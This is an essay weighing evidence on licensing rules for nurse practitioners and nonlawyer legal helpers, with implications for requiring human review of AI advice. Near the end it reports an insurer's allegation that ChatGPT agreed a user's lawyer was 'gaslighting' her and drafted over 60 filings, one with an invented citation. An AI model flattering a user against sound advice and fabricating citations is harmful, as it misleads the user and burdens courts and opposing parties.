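Full practice authority changes how nurse practitioners work. *State full practice authority regulations and nurse practitioner practice autonomy* (Slade, DePriest and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2018 survey of 20,830 nurse practitioners. Those in states with full practice authority were more than twice as likely to work in a clinic with no physician on site, and twice as likely to have no physician collaborator. The differences were smaller on four other measures of autonomy. They were larger in states where the law was more than ten years old, which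 suggests that clinics take years to adjust. Since the survey covers a single point in time, some of the gap may predate the laws.

Many practice agreements remain in place after the law stops requiring them. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *Research Snapshot* (2025) summarizes a newer study by Slade's team of 7,251 full-time nurse practitioners in places with full practice authority. Even where the law required no trial period, 32% still had a practice agreement. In 2024, 80% of those with an agreement said their employer required it, 14% said insurers did, and nearly 9% thought state law did.

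So repeal removes much less review than it appears to. As a rough calculation, suppose physicians review the charts of 57% of nurse practitioners before repeal, as in Martin and Alexander's survey. Afterward, 32% keep their agreements, and physicians still review charts for 57% of that group. The share with reviewed charts falls by 39 percentage points, from 57% to 18%. If chart review prevented ten hospitalizations for every 10,000 patients, repeal would add only about four hospitalizations. The true number would probably be lower, since employers who keep agreements voluntarily are likely to take review more seriously.

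Studies of repeal can still help a state decide whether to keep its law, but they show little about the effects of careful review. If a state repealed a rule that doctors must approve an AI's decisions and saw no change, that might only mean the doctors had been approving everything.

### Protection, or payment for something real?

Higher prices, better-paid physicians, flat outcomes and little reviewing together suggest that the rule protects physicians' income, though each can also be explained in other ways. Physicians' organizations have fought to keep such rules. AMA's *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025) presents as a success the defeat of more than 150 bills that year to widen what non-physicians may do.

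Higher prices may buy something the studies didn't measure, such as a longer visit with a physician. Physicians' pay may rise because they see more patients when nurse practitioners see fewer. Outcomes may appear unchanged because the measures were too coarse to detect a difference. Supervisors may review few charts because most nurse practitioners don't need it.

The fees may pay for a physician's availability, just as a town pays its firefighters even in a year without fires. A physician who takes a call about a difficult case twice a year may be worth having. It is hard to say whether that is worth $500 a month, because nurse practitioners have to pay the fee to stay in business, even if they think it isn't worth it.

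Fees may also compensate physicians for legal risk, which McMichael's results show is real. One commenter on Vitaglione's article, apparently a physician, wrote that $1,000 a month would not be nearly enough to take it on. If fees reflected this risk, though, new graduates should face them more often than experienced nurses, and Martin and Alexander found no significant difference. They did not test whether the amounts differed. The risk also depends on the contract. Federal Medicaid officials told one state that its agreements did not appear to make the physician professionally responsible for each of the nurse's services (*In our state, advanced practice nurses must have a collaborative practice agreement*, 2020).

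The same commenter added that a supervisor cannot catch a missed diagnosis without being there to review cases in real time. If so, a distant supervisor mainly gives an injured patient someone else to sue. That is of some benefit to the patient, but a state could provide the same benefit more directly by requiring nurse practitioners to carry enough malpractice insurance.

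## Do people without a law license give worse legal help?

Most US states have no equivalent of the nurse practitioner in law. Paralegals must work under a lawyer's supervision, and other nonlawyers who give legal advice risk prosecution for unauthorized practice. These rules also cover software, so in effect they already require human review of any AI that gives legal advice. Defenders of the rules usually argue that only lawyers are competent to give legal advice.

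In *Unauthorized Practice* (2026), Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research and concluded that specially trained nonlawyers can provide high-quality legal help. Both work at Stanford's center on the legal profession and openly argue for relaxing the rules against unlicensed practice. Their table covers twelve studies, from a 1938 survey in Connecticut to veterans' appeals in 2024. None of the studies assigned clients to lawyers or nonlawyers at random. The conclusion holds up fairly well for routine cases before agencies and tribunals, though with more exceptions than their table shows.

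### Benefit hearings

Some federal agencies have always let nonlawyers represent people, so their records are the easiest place to compare nonlawyers with lawyers. The table shows how often claimants won. The 1983 figures come from Hostetler's 1988 study, the 1985 figures from a Supreme Court case, and the 2024 figures from the veterans' board. The last column is calculated from the other three.

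| | No representative | Nonlawyer | Lawyer | Nonlawyers' gain as a share of lawyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security hearings, 1983 | 43.7% | 54.5% | 59% | 71% |
| Veterans' appeals, reported in 1985 | 15.2% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Veterans' appeals, 2024 | 29.7% | 37.5% | 42.7% | 60% |

Lawyers won more often in every comparison. Engstrom and Knowlton call the difference slight, and it usually is compared with the gap between having help and having none. But if the 1983 difference was real, one more claimant lost for every 22 who had a nonlawyer instead of a lawyer, and a disability benefit can be most of a person's income.

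Similar win rates may not mean that lawyers and nonlawyers are equally good, because the two groups may have had different cases. Suppose lawyers win 65% of simple cases and 45% of hard ones, while nonlawyers win 60% and 35%. If half of the lawyers' cases are simple and four-fifths of the nonlawyers' are, both groups win 55% overall, although lawyers are better at both kinds. Differences in cases can also make lawyers look better than they are. Lawyers in disability cases commonly get paid only if the claim succeeds, so they have reason to turn down weak claims.

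Judges who watch both groups avoid part of this problem, since they can allow for a hard case. Tackett (2000) surveyed 350 randomly chosen Social Security judges and got 146 replies, a response rate of 42%. Of those who replied, 88% rated lawyers' work good or satisfactory, and 60% said the same of nonlawyers'. Asked which group did better, 65% chose lawyers and 34% nonlawyers. Engstrom and Knowlton's table records this as lawyers being "modestly more effective", which seems generous to the nonlawyers, since two judges in five did not find their work even satisfactory. (The judges were themselves lawyers, which may have colored their answers.)

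### Where nonlawyers did badly

In the 1990s the political scientist Herbert Kritzer watched hearings in four settings in Wisconsin and analyzed who won. In unemployment appeals, lawyers did no better than nonlawyers overall. In Social Security disability appeals, lawyers did slightly better. In labor arbitration, outcomes depended on whether the advocate specialized in such cases, and specialist nonlawyers seemed to do better than nonspecialist lawyers.

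Tax appeals were the exception. Nonlawyers knew tax well enough, but many seldom appeared before the state's tax commission and did not understand its rules of evidence or formalities. Kritzer concluded that a good advocate needs to know the subject, the procedure, and the people who regularly take part. A tax preparer, or a lawyer new to the commission, may know only the subject.

Carpenter, Mark and Shanahan (2017) found a bigger gap in unemployment appeals in Washington, D.C., where human-resources firms often supply nonlawyers to represent employers. Against a worker with no representative, employers won 52.4% of the time with a lawyer and 32.5% with a nonlawyer. Many of the nonlawyers never came to the hearing, but those who came won about as often as lawyers. The researchers blame the firms for skipping hearings to save money. That is plausible, though a firm might also have sent someone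 only when it expected to win. Either way, employers who relied on these firms got worse representation, and a study that measured only the skill of individual representatives would have missed the reason.

### Legal aid in England and Wales

England and Wales don't generally forbid nonlawyers to give legal advice, so researchers there can study nonlawyers who work openly. The most thorough comparison is *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003). It covered 143 organizations that the government's legal aid scheme paid between 1997 and 1999 for advice on matters such as debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits. Of these, 43 were nonprofit agencies staffed almost entirely by nonlawyers, and nearly all the rest were firms of solicitors, the lawyers who advise the public directly. The study used records of 82,705 closed cases, a client survey, actors who posed as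 clients, and experienced solicitors trained to grade the case files.

The reviewers judged about a quarter of the files below the competent standard in both groups. They rated 41% of the nonlawyers' files above it, compared with 24% of the solicitors'. Solicitors were also about a quarter as likely as nonlawyer agencies to win money for clients in welfare benefits cases, after adjustment for the type of case and the time spent on it. They were about half as likely in employment cases, and the results in housing cases were mixed.

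Engstrom and Knowlton call this the most rigorous study of the question, and they are probably right, but they leave out several findings that a legislator would want to know. The nonlawyers cost about twice as much per case as the solicitors, even though the usual argument for opening the market is that nonlawyers cost less. They cost more because they spent at least two and a half hours longer on comparable cases. They had a reason to take longer, since their contracts required 1,100 hours of work a year from each caseworker, while solicitors had better-paid work to return to. The nonlawyers' files still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for time.

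The reviewers also knew whose files they were marking. The actors who posed as clients found more problems with first interviews at the nonlawyer agencies, where a volunteer often saw the client before any specialist did, though the difference could be due to chance. They had difficulty getting seen in 5 of 12 visits to those agencies, compared with 5 of 33 visits to solicitors' firms.

Debt cases suggest that limits on what nonlawyers may do can affect the advice they give. Solicitors disputed whether the client owed the money in 48% of their debt cases, and nonlawyers did so in 11%. The nonlawyers nearly always negotiated a repayment schedule instead, often for all of a client's debts at once. That may have been what most clients needed. But the nonlawyers' agencies could not take cases to court, and a helper who can't litigate may stop looking for debts that a court would throw out.

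The study did include one randomized comparison, which assigned solicitors' firms to three ways of being paid. The firms that received a fixed sum for handling a minimum number of cases did the worst work. All the firms had the same license, so the license did not stop quality from falling when payment rewarded volume.

### Training, with or without a license

Several of these studies suggest that specialization predicts quality better than a license does. The clearest American example is Duquette and Ramsey's 1987 study of children in abuse and neglect cases in Genesee County, Michigan. Some children had a court-appointed lawyer without special training, and others had a specially trained lawyer, law student or volunteer. The trained nonlawyers did as well as the trained lawyers. Compared with the lawyers without special training, they investigated more, saw more of the child and family,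 and got quicker decisions and more specific court orders.

This is good evidence for training but weaker evidence against requiring lawyers, because the program chose its nonlawyers carefully and lawyers supervised them. The study can't show how the volunteers would have done alone, and someone who favors mandatory supervision could cite it too.

Genn and Genn (1989) examined more than 3,700 case files from tribunals in England and Wales. According to Moorhead and colleagues, specialist nonlawyers made the most difference in welfare cases and lawyers in employment cases, while the two groups differed little in immigration and mental health cases. Experience with the type of case was again the common factor.

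*Lawyer Specialization* (Moorhead, 2010) reports that expert reviewers marked 30% of solicitors' files below standard when the firm had a specialist contract for that area of law, and 43% when it did not. The figures were 21% and 47% in welfare benefits, but there was no gap in housing. The nonprofit agencies' files again scored higher than those of the specialist solicitors. A specialist contract required the firm to have an experienced person supervising work in that area, so the gap between firms may reflect good supervision as much as the skill of whoever handled the file. That makes the study some of the better evidence that a reviewer who knows the subject can help.

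In another study from the same article, researchers posing as clients took debt, housing and education problems to 294 legal aid providers that specialized in something else. Most turned the client away or suggested another adviser, but some chose to give advice. Experts assessed 50 of these cases and judged that 40% of the clients had received a plan that would damage their interests and another 8% had received one that was counterproductive. The providers included solicitors and nonprofit agencies, and all held the scheme's quality mark.

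The sample is small, and no specialists handled the same problems, so we can't tell how many of the plans they would have got right. Still, a statute that requires "a licensed attorney" to approve an AI's advice on evictions would accept a lawyer who has never handled an eviction case.

### Wills and satisfied customers

In 2011, British regulators paid for a test that did hide the author's identity. IFF Research's *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services* describes how ordinary people bought wills from solicitors, from unlicensed will-writing companies and from other sources, or made their own with a kit or website. Experts then assessed 101 of the wills without knowing who had written them, as the Law Gazette reported. About a quarter failed, usually because they did not suit the client's circumstances. Solicitors and will-writing companies each failed about one time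 in five, according to the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal services in England and Wales. Self-made wills failed considerably more often, and those made online had the lowest average quality score. (The websites of 2011 were mostly fill-in forms, so this is little guide to how a current language model would do.)

Engstrom and Knowlton take this as showing no difference between solicitors and the rest. The sample is too small to show that, because it included only 24 wills by will-writers, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Losing the will*. Five failures out of 24 would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 9% to 40%, so will-writers could be much better than solicitors or much worse.

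The companies also behaved worse as sellers. Among people who bought extra services, 36% of the will-writing companies' customers felt pressured to buy them, compared with 17% of solicitors' customers. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, was campaigning at the time to have will-writing reserved by law. The Legal Services Consumer Panel's *Will writing, probate and estate administration* recommended regulating the work, but the panel's chair said this did not mean "giving solicitors a monopoly", as The Justice Gap's *Where there's a will…* reported. Given the failure rates of both groups, it was hard to justify either a monopoly for solicitors or leaving the work unregulated.

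IFF Research also surveyed 500 people who had recently made a will, and 79% of them rated its quality at eight or more out of ten. Even among people who had made their own, 71% did. Clients can tell whether someone was polite, prompt and clear, but a flaw in a will may not be discovered until after the client dies.

Studies that rely on clients' opinions make up a fair share of the evidence for nonlawyers, but those opinions can't show who got the law right, which is a reason to discount them. In a 1990 California survey, 76% of people who got help from a nonlawyer were happy with it, compared with 64% of those who got help from a lawyer, but only 292 of the 27,450 questionnaires the State Bar mailed came back (1.1%). The 1938 Connecticut survey found the same pattern, and so did Moorhead's client survey (76% against 70%, with 28% responding). These answers do show that people often find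 nonlawyers attentive, which matters to someone going through a divorce.

### Arizona, Utah and Alaska

Since 2020, about a dozen states have let some nonlawyers do work that used to require a lawyer. The state that has gone furthest is Arizona, where licensed legal paraprofessionals can represent clients in court without supervision in certain types of case. In a 2024 state survey, all 34 clients who answered were satisfied. Among judges, 88% agreed that the paraprofessionals knew the court's rules, compared with 55% among lawyers. Lawyers compete with paraprofessionals, which may explain some of the difference. Most judges and lawyers thought that hearings took longer with a paraprofessional, and both groups saw a need for more training in procedure and evidence. Only 38% of the judges responded, and the state did not report how many clients it asked.

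*Outcomes of Nonlawyer Legal Practitioner Models* (Marsh, 2026) describes complaints about Arizona's program as minimal. A low count is reassuring but hard to interpret without the number of cases and the complaint rate for lawyers, especially because clients can't always recognize a mistake. Engstrom and Knowlton give no complaint or harm rates for Arizona, Utah or Alaska, though the case for these programs depends heavily on those numbers.

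Utah's regulatory sandbox lets organizations apply for a waiver of the unauthorized practice rules. One of them, the Timpanogos Legal Center, used nonlawyer advocates to help people seek protection from domestic abusers. Between June 2021 and June 2024 its advocates worked on 225 petitions. Judges granted temporary orders in 205 cases and later refused a final order in 17 of those. The center's clients were about twice as likely to get an order as petitioners across the state, some of whom had lawyers. Some of that difference may come from advocates advising people with weak cases not to file, which nobody does for a person acting alone.

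Alaska's legal aid organization trains and supervises community justice workers, who handle narrow tasks. When the number of people seeking its help with late or refused food benefits rose by 2,000% between 2022 and 2023, it trained about 60 of these workers to assist its 25 staff lawyers. The workers resolved every delay case they took during the pilot. By 2025 they had helped clients recover $23.6 million in more than 1,400 cases. Their success in the pilot was probably due partly to the type of case, since an agency that is late with benefits has little defense. But the organization had more of these simple cases than its lawyers could have handled.

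Minnesota's evaluation was smaller still, with responses from 17 clients, 15 of them satisfied, and 13 supervising lawyers, 12 of them very satisfied. Washington State started the first of the modern programs in 2015. Candidates needed a degree, 1,500 hours of work experience and a pass in an exam much like the bar's to be allowed to help with family law outside the courtroom. The clients researchers interviewed all described the help as competent, but the state stopped admitting people to the program in 2020, citing the cost and the small number who had applied. Few people seem to have found qualifying worth the trouble, so a standard that keeps quality high can also leave almost no one to provide the service.

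### Compared with no help

Most of this research compares nonlawyers with lawyers, but many people will not have a lawyer either way. Even fairly inexperienced lawyers charge about $300 an hour, and legal aid organizations turn away half of the eligible people who ask for help. In about three-quarters of US civil cases, at least one side has no lawyer. Many people sued over a debt never respond, and in some courts more than 90% of debt cases end in a default judgment for the collector because the defendant did not answer. In an audit of 100 debt cases in one county, 15 had errors that should have prevented the judgment.

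The evidence for nonlawyers is stronger when the alternative is no representative. Claimants with nonlawyer representatives did better than those with none in all three rows of the table of benefit claims. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022) studied 7.4 million disability applications and estimated that representation, counting lawyers and nonlawyers together, raised the chance of an initial award from about 32% to 55%. Representatives may have picked the better claims, which would exaggerate the benefit of representation.

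Engstrom and Knowlton go further, writing that there is "not a shred of evidence" that anyone does better alone than with a trained specialist. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a randomized trial by Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), which offered law students' help to some people appealing over unemployment benefits. The offer delayed their decisions, which is costly for someone out of work, and did not raise their chances of winning. The trial doesn't refute the claim, because it tested the offer rather than the help itself and students are not specialists. In another randomized trial, in New York City's housing court, tenants who got a lawyer did much better than those who didn't. Help evidently makes a large difference in some kinds of cases and little in others.

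Bad help can also be worse than none. In Moorhead's test, clients who got a damaging plan would have been better off if the adviser had sent them away.

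## What evidence have courts asked for when a profession defends its monopoly?

To win an unauthorized-practice case, a state usually has to prove only that someone did reserved work without a license, not that the work harmed anyone. A profession has to defend the restriction itself mainly in antitrust and free-speech cases. Some judges in those cases have asked for proof that unlicensed people cause harm, and others have upheld the rules without it.

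### Who complains

*Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, by Rhode and Ricca, reports a summer 2013 survey of the officials who enforce the rules against unauthorized legal practice. Responses came from 47 offices, though not all of them answered every question. Of those that could say who complained, 74% received no more than half of their complaints from consumers, and 42% received more than half from lawyers. While 84% of respondents considered unauthorized practice a threat to the public, 69% could not recall a serious injury in the previous year. A New Hampshire official knew of no cases of harm but knew of some in which the unlicensed help had been useful.

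These figures suggest, as Rhode and Ricca conclude, that lawyers' interests influence enforcement, but complaints from lawyers aren't always self-interested. A lawyer who takes over a botched divorce may notice an error the client would miss. The state bar's counsel in New Mexico said that the office heard about unauthorized practice only when it went very wrong. The officials were also answering from memory, but they had good reason to remember any injuries, which are the best justification for their work.

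The main exception was immigration. Almost every official who recalled an injury mentioned fraud against immigrants, who had typically paid a lot of money and got nothing. Some of the sellers call themselves "notarios", a title that in parts of Latin America belongs to trained legal professionals. Complaints probably understate this harm because undocumented victims are often unwilling to go to the authorities. Yet only 3% of the court decisions that Rhode and Ricca reviewed concerned immigration. They suggest that prosecutors may use fraud and theft laws instead, or that officials settle most of these cases informally.

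Enforcement has come to rely more on complaints from consumers over time. In Rhode's earlier survey, from 1979, 2% of the 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints came from customers and involved a specific injury. By 2013, 71% of the offices received more than a quarter of their complaints from consumers.

### Cases that need no proof of harm

Few of these disputes reach a judge. Nearly half of the officials said that most or almost all of their cases ended informally, typically with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter, and 88% reported ten or fewer court proceedings a year. If someone stops work after getting such a letter, the state never has to show that the work was dangerous.

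Rhode and Ricca also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years. In 56%, the court at least mentioned protecting the public. In 25%, it analyzed whether the unlicensed work had caused or could cause harm, often only to set the penalty. In 11%, it considered whether the work met a public need.

The Ohio Supreme Court has held that it need not consider evidence of actual harm, because the restriction on help from nonlawyers exists to prevent harm. That is reasonable in a single prosecution if someone has already shown that the rule prevents harm in general. For example, it is reasonable to fine a speeding driver who hit nobody, because research has established that speed makes crashes worse. Rhode and Ricca found little comparable evidence for broad bans on help from nonlawyers, outside a few areas such as immigration and foreclosure.

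A few courts have weighed the public's interest when deciding which work requires a law license. In 2004 Ohio's Supreme Court let nonlawyers do some of the work of representing people in workers' compensation claims, because the work took no special skill and their help made the process faster and cheaper. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2003 that drafting ordinary leases, mortgages and deeds did not require a law license. In 2011 the highest court in Massachusetts decided that preparing deeds was the practice of law but preparing settlement forms was not. Preparing a deed is no riskier in Massachusetts than in Michigan, so the difference reflects how each court defined legal work.

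### Boards run by competitors

Antitrust law lets competitors and regulators challenge the professionals who enforce a restriction. The leading case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), was about teeth whitening. Dentists charged substantial fees for it, and when other businesses began offering it for less, dentists complained to the state dental board. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, few of the complaints warned of harm to customers, and most were about the low prices. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists. The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, and the nondentists stopped offering the service.

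The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with suppressing competition. The board said it was protecting public safety. The commission rejected that defense, partly because of evidence that teeth whitening by nondentists was safe. The Supreme Court ruled only on whether the board was exempt from antitrust law as an arm of the state. It held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

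The ruling doesn't require a state to justify its restrictions. If North Carolina's legislature had passed a law reserving teeth whitening for dentists, the law would have been exempt from antitrust challenge, whatever its effect on prices. Most of the AI mandates in the first section are statutes, so antitrust law can be used mainly against rules that professional boards write or interpret themselves.

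*Teladoc v. Texas Medical Board* involved something close to a human-review mandate. Teladoc connected patients with physicians by telephone. The medical board, most of whose members were physicians, adopted a rule that in effect required an in-person examination before a physician could prescribe. A federal judge blocked the rule in May 2015. Teladoc had offered evidence that the rule would raise prices and reduce access to care, while the board's evidence that the rule would improve care was largely anecdotal.

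The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which involves estimating who is likely to win, so no court finally decided whether prescribing by telephone was safe. Texas dropped the requirement by statute in 2017, and the lawsuit ended. Even so, a medical board had to defend its rule with evidence about patients, which is rarely required in prosecutions for unauthorized practice.

### Software that fills in forms

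In the late 1990s, Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people produce wills, leases and similar documents. A Texas committee on unauthorized practice sued, and in 1999 a federal court ruled that selling the program was the unauthorized practice of law. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the appeals court set the ruling aside. Because the company won through a change in the law, the courts never had to decide whether the software was harmful.

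LegalZoom, which sells legal documents that customers complete by answering questions online, has faced similar claims in several states. In a 2011 Missouri case, a federal court found that it had practiced law without authorization. The court referred to the risks of such services but, as Rhode and Ricca note, did not discuss whether any customer had suffered a specific harm. The parties reached a settlement that did not ban the service. Virginia's state bar also considers companies like LegalZoom to be practicing law without a license, although its ethics counsel told Rhode and Ricca that the bar had been unable to prove that nonlawyers cause harm when they prepare routine documents.

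LegalZoom's evidence was no better than its opponents'. In filings made before it went public, the company reported that nine out of ten customers it surveyed would recommend it, but those customers would have had trouble telling a valid will from a defective one.

LegalZoom fought the North Carolina state bar for years and filed an antitrust suit against it after the teeth-whitening decision. They settled in 2015. A state law passed in 2016 lets websites sell legal documents if, among other conditions, a lawyer licensed in North Carolina has reviewed each blank template. This early human-review mandate for legal software differs from most AI mandates because the lawyer checks the template once, not every customer's document. If a review takes $2,000 worth of time and 10,000 people use the template, it costs 20 cents per customer.

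The lawyer's check does not show whether a customer has chosen the right document or filled it in correctly. It also wouldn't work for a chatbot that writes a new document each time, though a state could require lawyers to test a sample of the chatbot's documents.

### When advice counts as speech

People without a license can also argue that a ban on giving advice violates the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court first decides whether the law restricts speech or restricts conduct that happens to involve talking. If it restricts speech, the court asks whether the restriction depends on the topic or the message. If it does, the law faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. If it doesn't, the law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech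 than needed. The government bears the burden of proof under either test.

In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for a veterinarian who had advised pet owners from a distance without examining their animals. Texas argued that its rule against this regulated professional conduct, but the court found that it regulated speech. As the Second Circuit, which covers New York, summarized the reasoning in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), Texas punished the veterinarian only for sharing an opinion with a bird's owner, not for looking at charts. Texas could not justify the rule even under intermediate scrutiny.

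In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit reached a similar result for Lauren Richwine, a "death doula" in Indiana who advises dying people and their families. It did not need to choose between the two tests, because the state's licensing law failed even the less demanding one.

### The Upsolve case

The fullest argument over evidence comes from a case about New York's one-page form for answering debt collection lawsuits. These make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts, and 70% to 90% of them end in default judgments. Defendants can answer by ticking boxes on the form, but the boxes include defenses such as "laches", a legal term for waiting too long to sue. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to explain the form and advise people which boxes to tick. One of the volunteers was the Reverend John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx.

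Upsolve's volunteers would work for free and follow a guide that outside experts had reviewed. They would not draft legal papers or appear in court. Both sides agreed that the volunteers' work would be unauthorized practice of law in New York, because they would give individual legal advice without a law license or a lawyer's supervision. Upsolve sued in 2022, before it had advised anyone.

That May, Judge Paul Crotty applied strict scrutiny and barred the state from enforcing the rules against Upsolve's program while the case continued. The program then ran for years and was successful, according to the Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026). The institute represents Upsolve and gives no figures.

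The Second Circuit reversed the order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules regulated speech, and it rejected the state's argument that they covered only the mental work of applying law to facts. New York presumably wouldn't prosecute a volunteer who worked out legal advice but never shared it. But the court found that the rules don't depend on the message, because they apply equally to advice for creditors and for debtors. It sent the case back for a judge to apply intermediate scrutiny. It also left open whether drafting court papers counts as speech, which will matter for AI systems that write them.

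On March 5, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed Upsolve's suit over New York's limits on the unauthorized practice of law. *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of the ruling. Kaplan accepted that the state bears the burden of proof but held that a court may sometimes find from the complaint alone that the state has met it. Licensing requires education, exams and a character check, and Kaplan reasoned that these plainly reduce the risk of incompetent or dishonest advice. Upsolve had also conceded in its complaint that the rules protect consumers "in many applications".

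Upsolve argued that its volunteers would give accurate advice. Kaplan considered that irrelevant because the test covers everyone who might give organized legal advice to people facing a lawsuit, not only Upsolve's volunteers. He also accepted that New York could have required a shorter course of training instead of a full license. But under intermediate scrutiny, the state need not choose the least restrictive option, and judges must defer to its reasonable view of how much protection is wise. Kaplan wrote that "no amount of extrinsic evidence" could show that the requirements for becoming a lawyer were too burdensome.

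There is a sensible argument for this approach. Licensing would become unworkable if every would-be adviser could demand a trial about their own competence, and judges have no special skill at deciding how long training should last. Some of Upsolve's opponents also had no business to lose. In the first appeal, civil legal services organizations and consumer law experts filed a brief supporting the state, while the NAACP and 22 scholars who study legal services supported Upsolve.

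But the ruling meant that no court looked at how the program had worked. New York had let volunteers advise debtors under the injunction, and their records could have shown how often people answered their lawsuits, how often the advice was wrong, and how the cases ended. The court could uphold the rule without considering studies of nonlawyers' work like those in the previous section, or comparing the volunteers' results with those of lawyers or with the default judgments that most defendants get.

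### The question now on appeal

On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the 2025 decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported. Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's reasoning. Upsolve has also appealed Kaplan's ruling to the Second Circuit, which had apparently not decided the case by early December 2026.

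Writing for a free-market think tank, Ilya Shapiro argues in *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) that the Second Circuit applies intermediate scrutiny in two incompatible ways. In *Cornelio v. Connecticut* (2022), a case about disclosure rules for sex offenders, the court revived a lawsuit and insisted that the state justify its restriction. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), it upheld New York's licensing requirement for mental health counselors without requiring evidence.

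Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist licensed in Virginia, wanted to keep treating clients online after they moved to New York. Shapiro lists questions the court could have examined, including whether licensed counselors from other states harm New Yorkers, whether unlicensed counselors had caused problems before the licensing law took effect in 2005, and why New York apparently could do without the requirement during the pandemic but needed it again afterward. The pandemic period would have allowed a before-and-after comparison like the one researchers made for nurse practitioners. In June 2026 Brokamp won a similar suit against Washington, D.C., which had barred out-of-district therapists from seeing its residents online.

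Other courts are also divided. Shapiro reports that the Fourth Circuit, in the North Carolina dispute over drone maps, described two versions of the test. One requires evidence that a law doesn't burden too much speech, while the other, for rules on professional conduct, requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. Whether a state has to produce evidence can therefore depend on how the court labels the activity before it hears about harm.

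A recent Supreme Court decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), makes it harder for a state to avoid free-speech review by calling talk a form of treatment. A Colorado counselor had challenged a ban on conversion therapy for minors, which is counseling that tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Shapiro thinks the decision presumably overturned an older ruling that had treated a similar ban as a rule about professional conduct, and Upsolve argues that it undermines *Brokamp*. It may help Upsolve less than its lawyers hope, because a conversion therapy ban allows some advice and forbids the opposite advice, while New York's rules apply to all legal advice.

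### Constitutional and still protectionist

A win for New York on appeal would not show that its rules do more good than harm. Suppose volunteers advise 400 people who would otherwise have lost by default, and 40 get bad advice. Those 40 may be no worse off than if they had never answered the lawsuit. But for Kaplan's purposes, the risk of bad advice is enough to show that the license serves the public. The 360 people who would have got good advice matter to the test only as listeners to speech the state has restricted.

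The constitutional test also doesn't depend on who profits. A protectionist law could reserve simple work for a profession, double the price of that work and still be constitutional, as long as the license plausibly prevents some incompetence.

A court might also strike down a useful rule because the state's lawyers failed to collect evidence for it. And a rule can be harmful without being protectionist. Lawyers probably earn little from people who can't afford to defend a debt case, so debt collectors, who win when nobody answers the lawsuit, may be the businesses that gain most from keeping Upsolve's volunteers out.

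### Chatbots in court

According to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions*, it is unclear whether AI tools that advise consumers on legal matters are practicing law without a license, and both the rules and their enforcement vary between states. One reason is that many states have no usable definition of the practice of law. Rhode and Ricca found that some states prohibit it without defining it, and others define it, in effect, as whatever lawyers do.

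*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first tests, a case in federal court in Illinois. Nippon Life, an insurer, alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and a year later asked a lawyer about reopening it. The lawyer replied that the release she had signed ruled this out. Dela Torre then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. According to the insurer, ChatGPT agreed, and Dela Torre dismissed the lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings, which included one invented citation.

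Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and violating Illinois's law against unlicensed practice, which was written for individuals. Kalish considers Illinois's 1917 ban on corporations providing legal services the obvious fit, but the insurer did not invoke it. Kalish notes that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the older law. The exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't cover those who help them.

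OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice, and also argues that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to aid an abuse of the courts. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is the company, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026.

The harm Nippon Life alleges differs from the harm that licensing laws were written to prevent. When the Illinois Supreme Court applied the state's early licensing law in 1841, it said the restriction protected the person represented from the ignorance and mistakes of "pretenders". Nippon Life, by contrast, was the opposing party and had to answer the filings. That burden is real, and more opponents and courts may face it. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

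A rule requiring a lawyer to approve such filings would probably have stopped most of Dela Torre's, since a lawyer had already said the case was over. It would also stop people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer. A court could decide the licensing claim without finding out how many people are in either group.

The line New York's courts have drawn also creates a problem for chatbots. Kaplan wrote that Upsolve could post its training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense, because general information is legal and only advice to a particular person needs a license. Someone might paste a debt lawsuit into a chatbot that had read the guide and ask which boxes to tick. If the same line applies to software, the chatbot's answer would probably count as individual advice, even if every word came from the guide.

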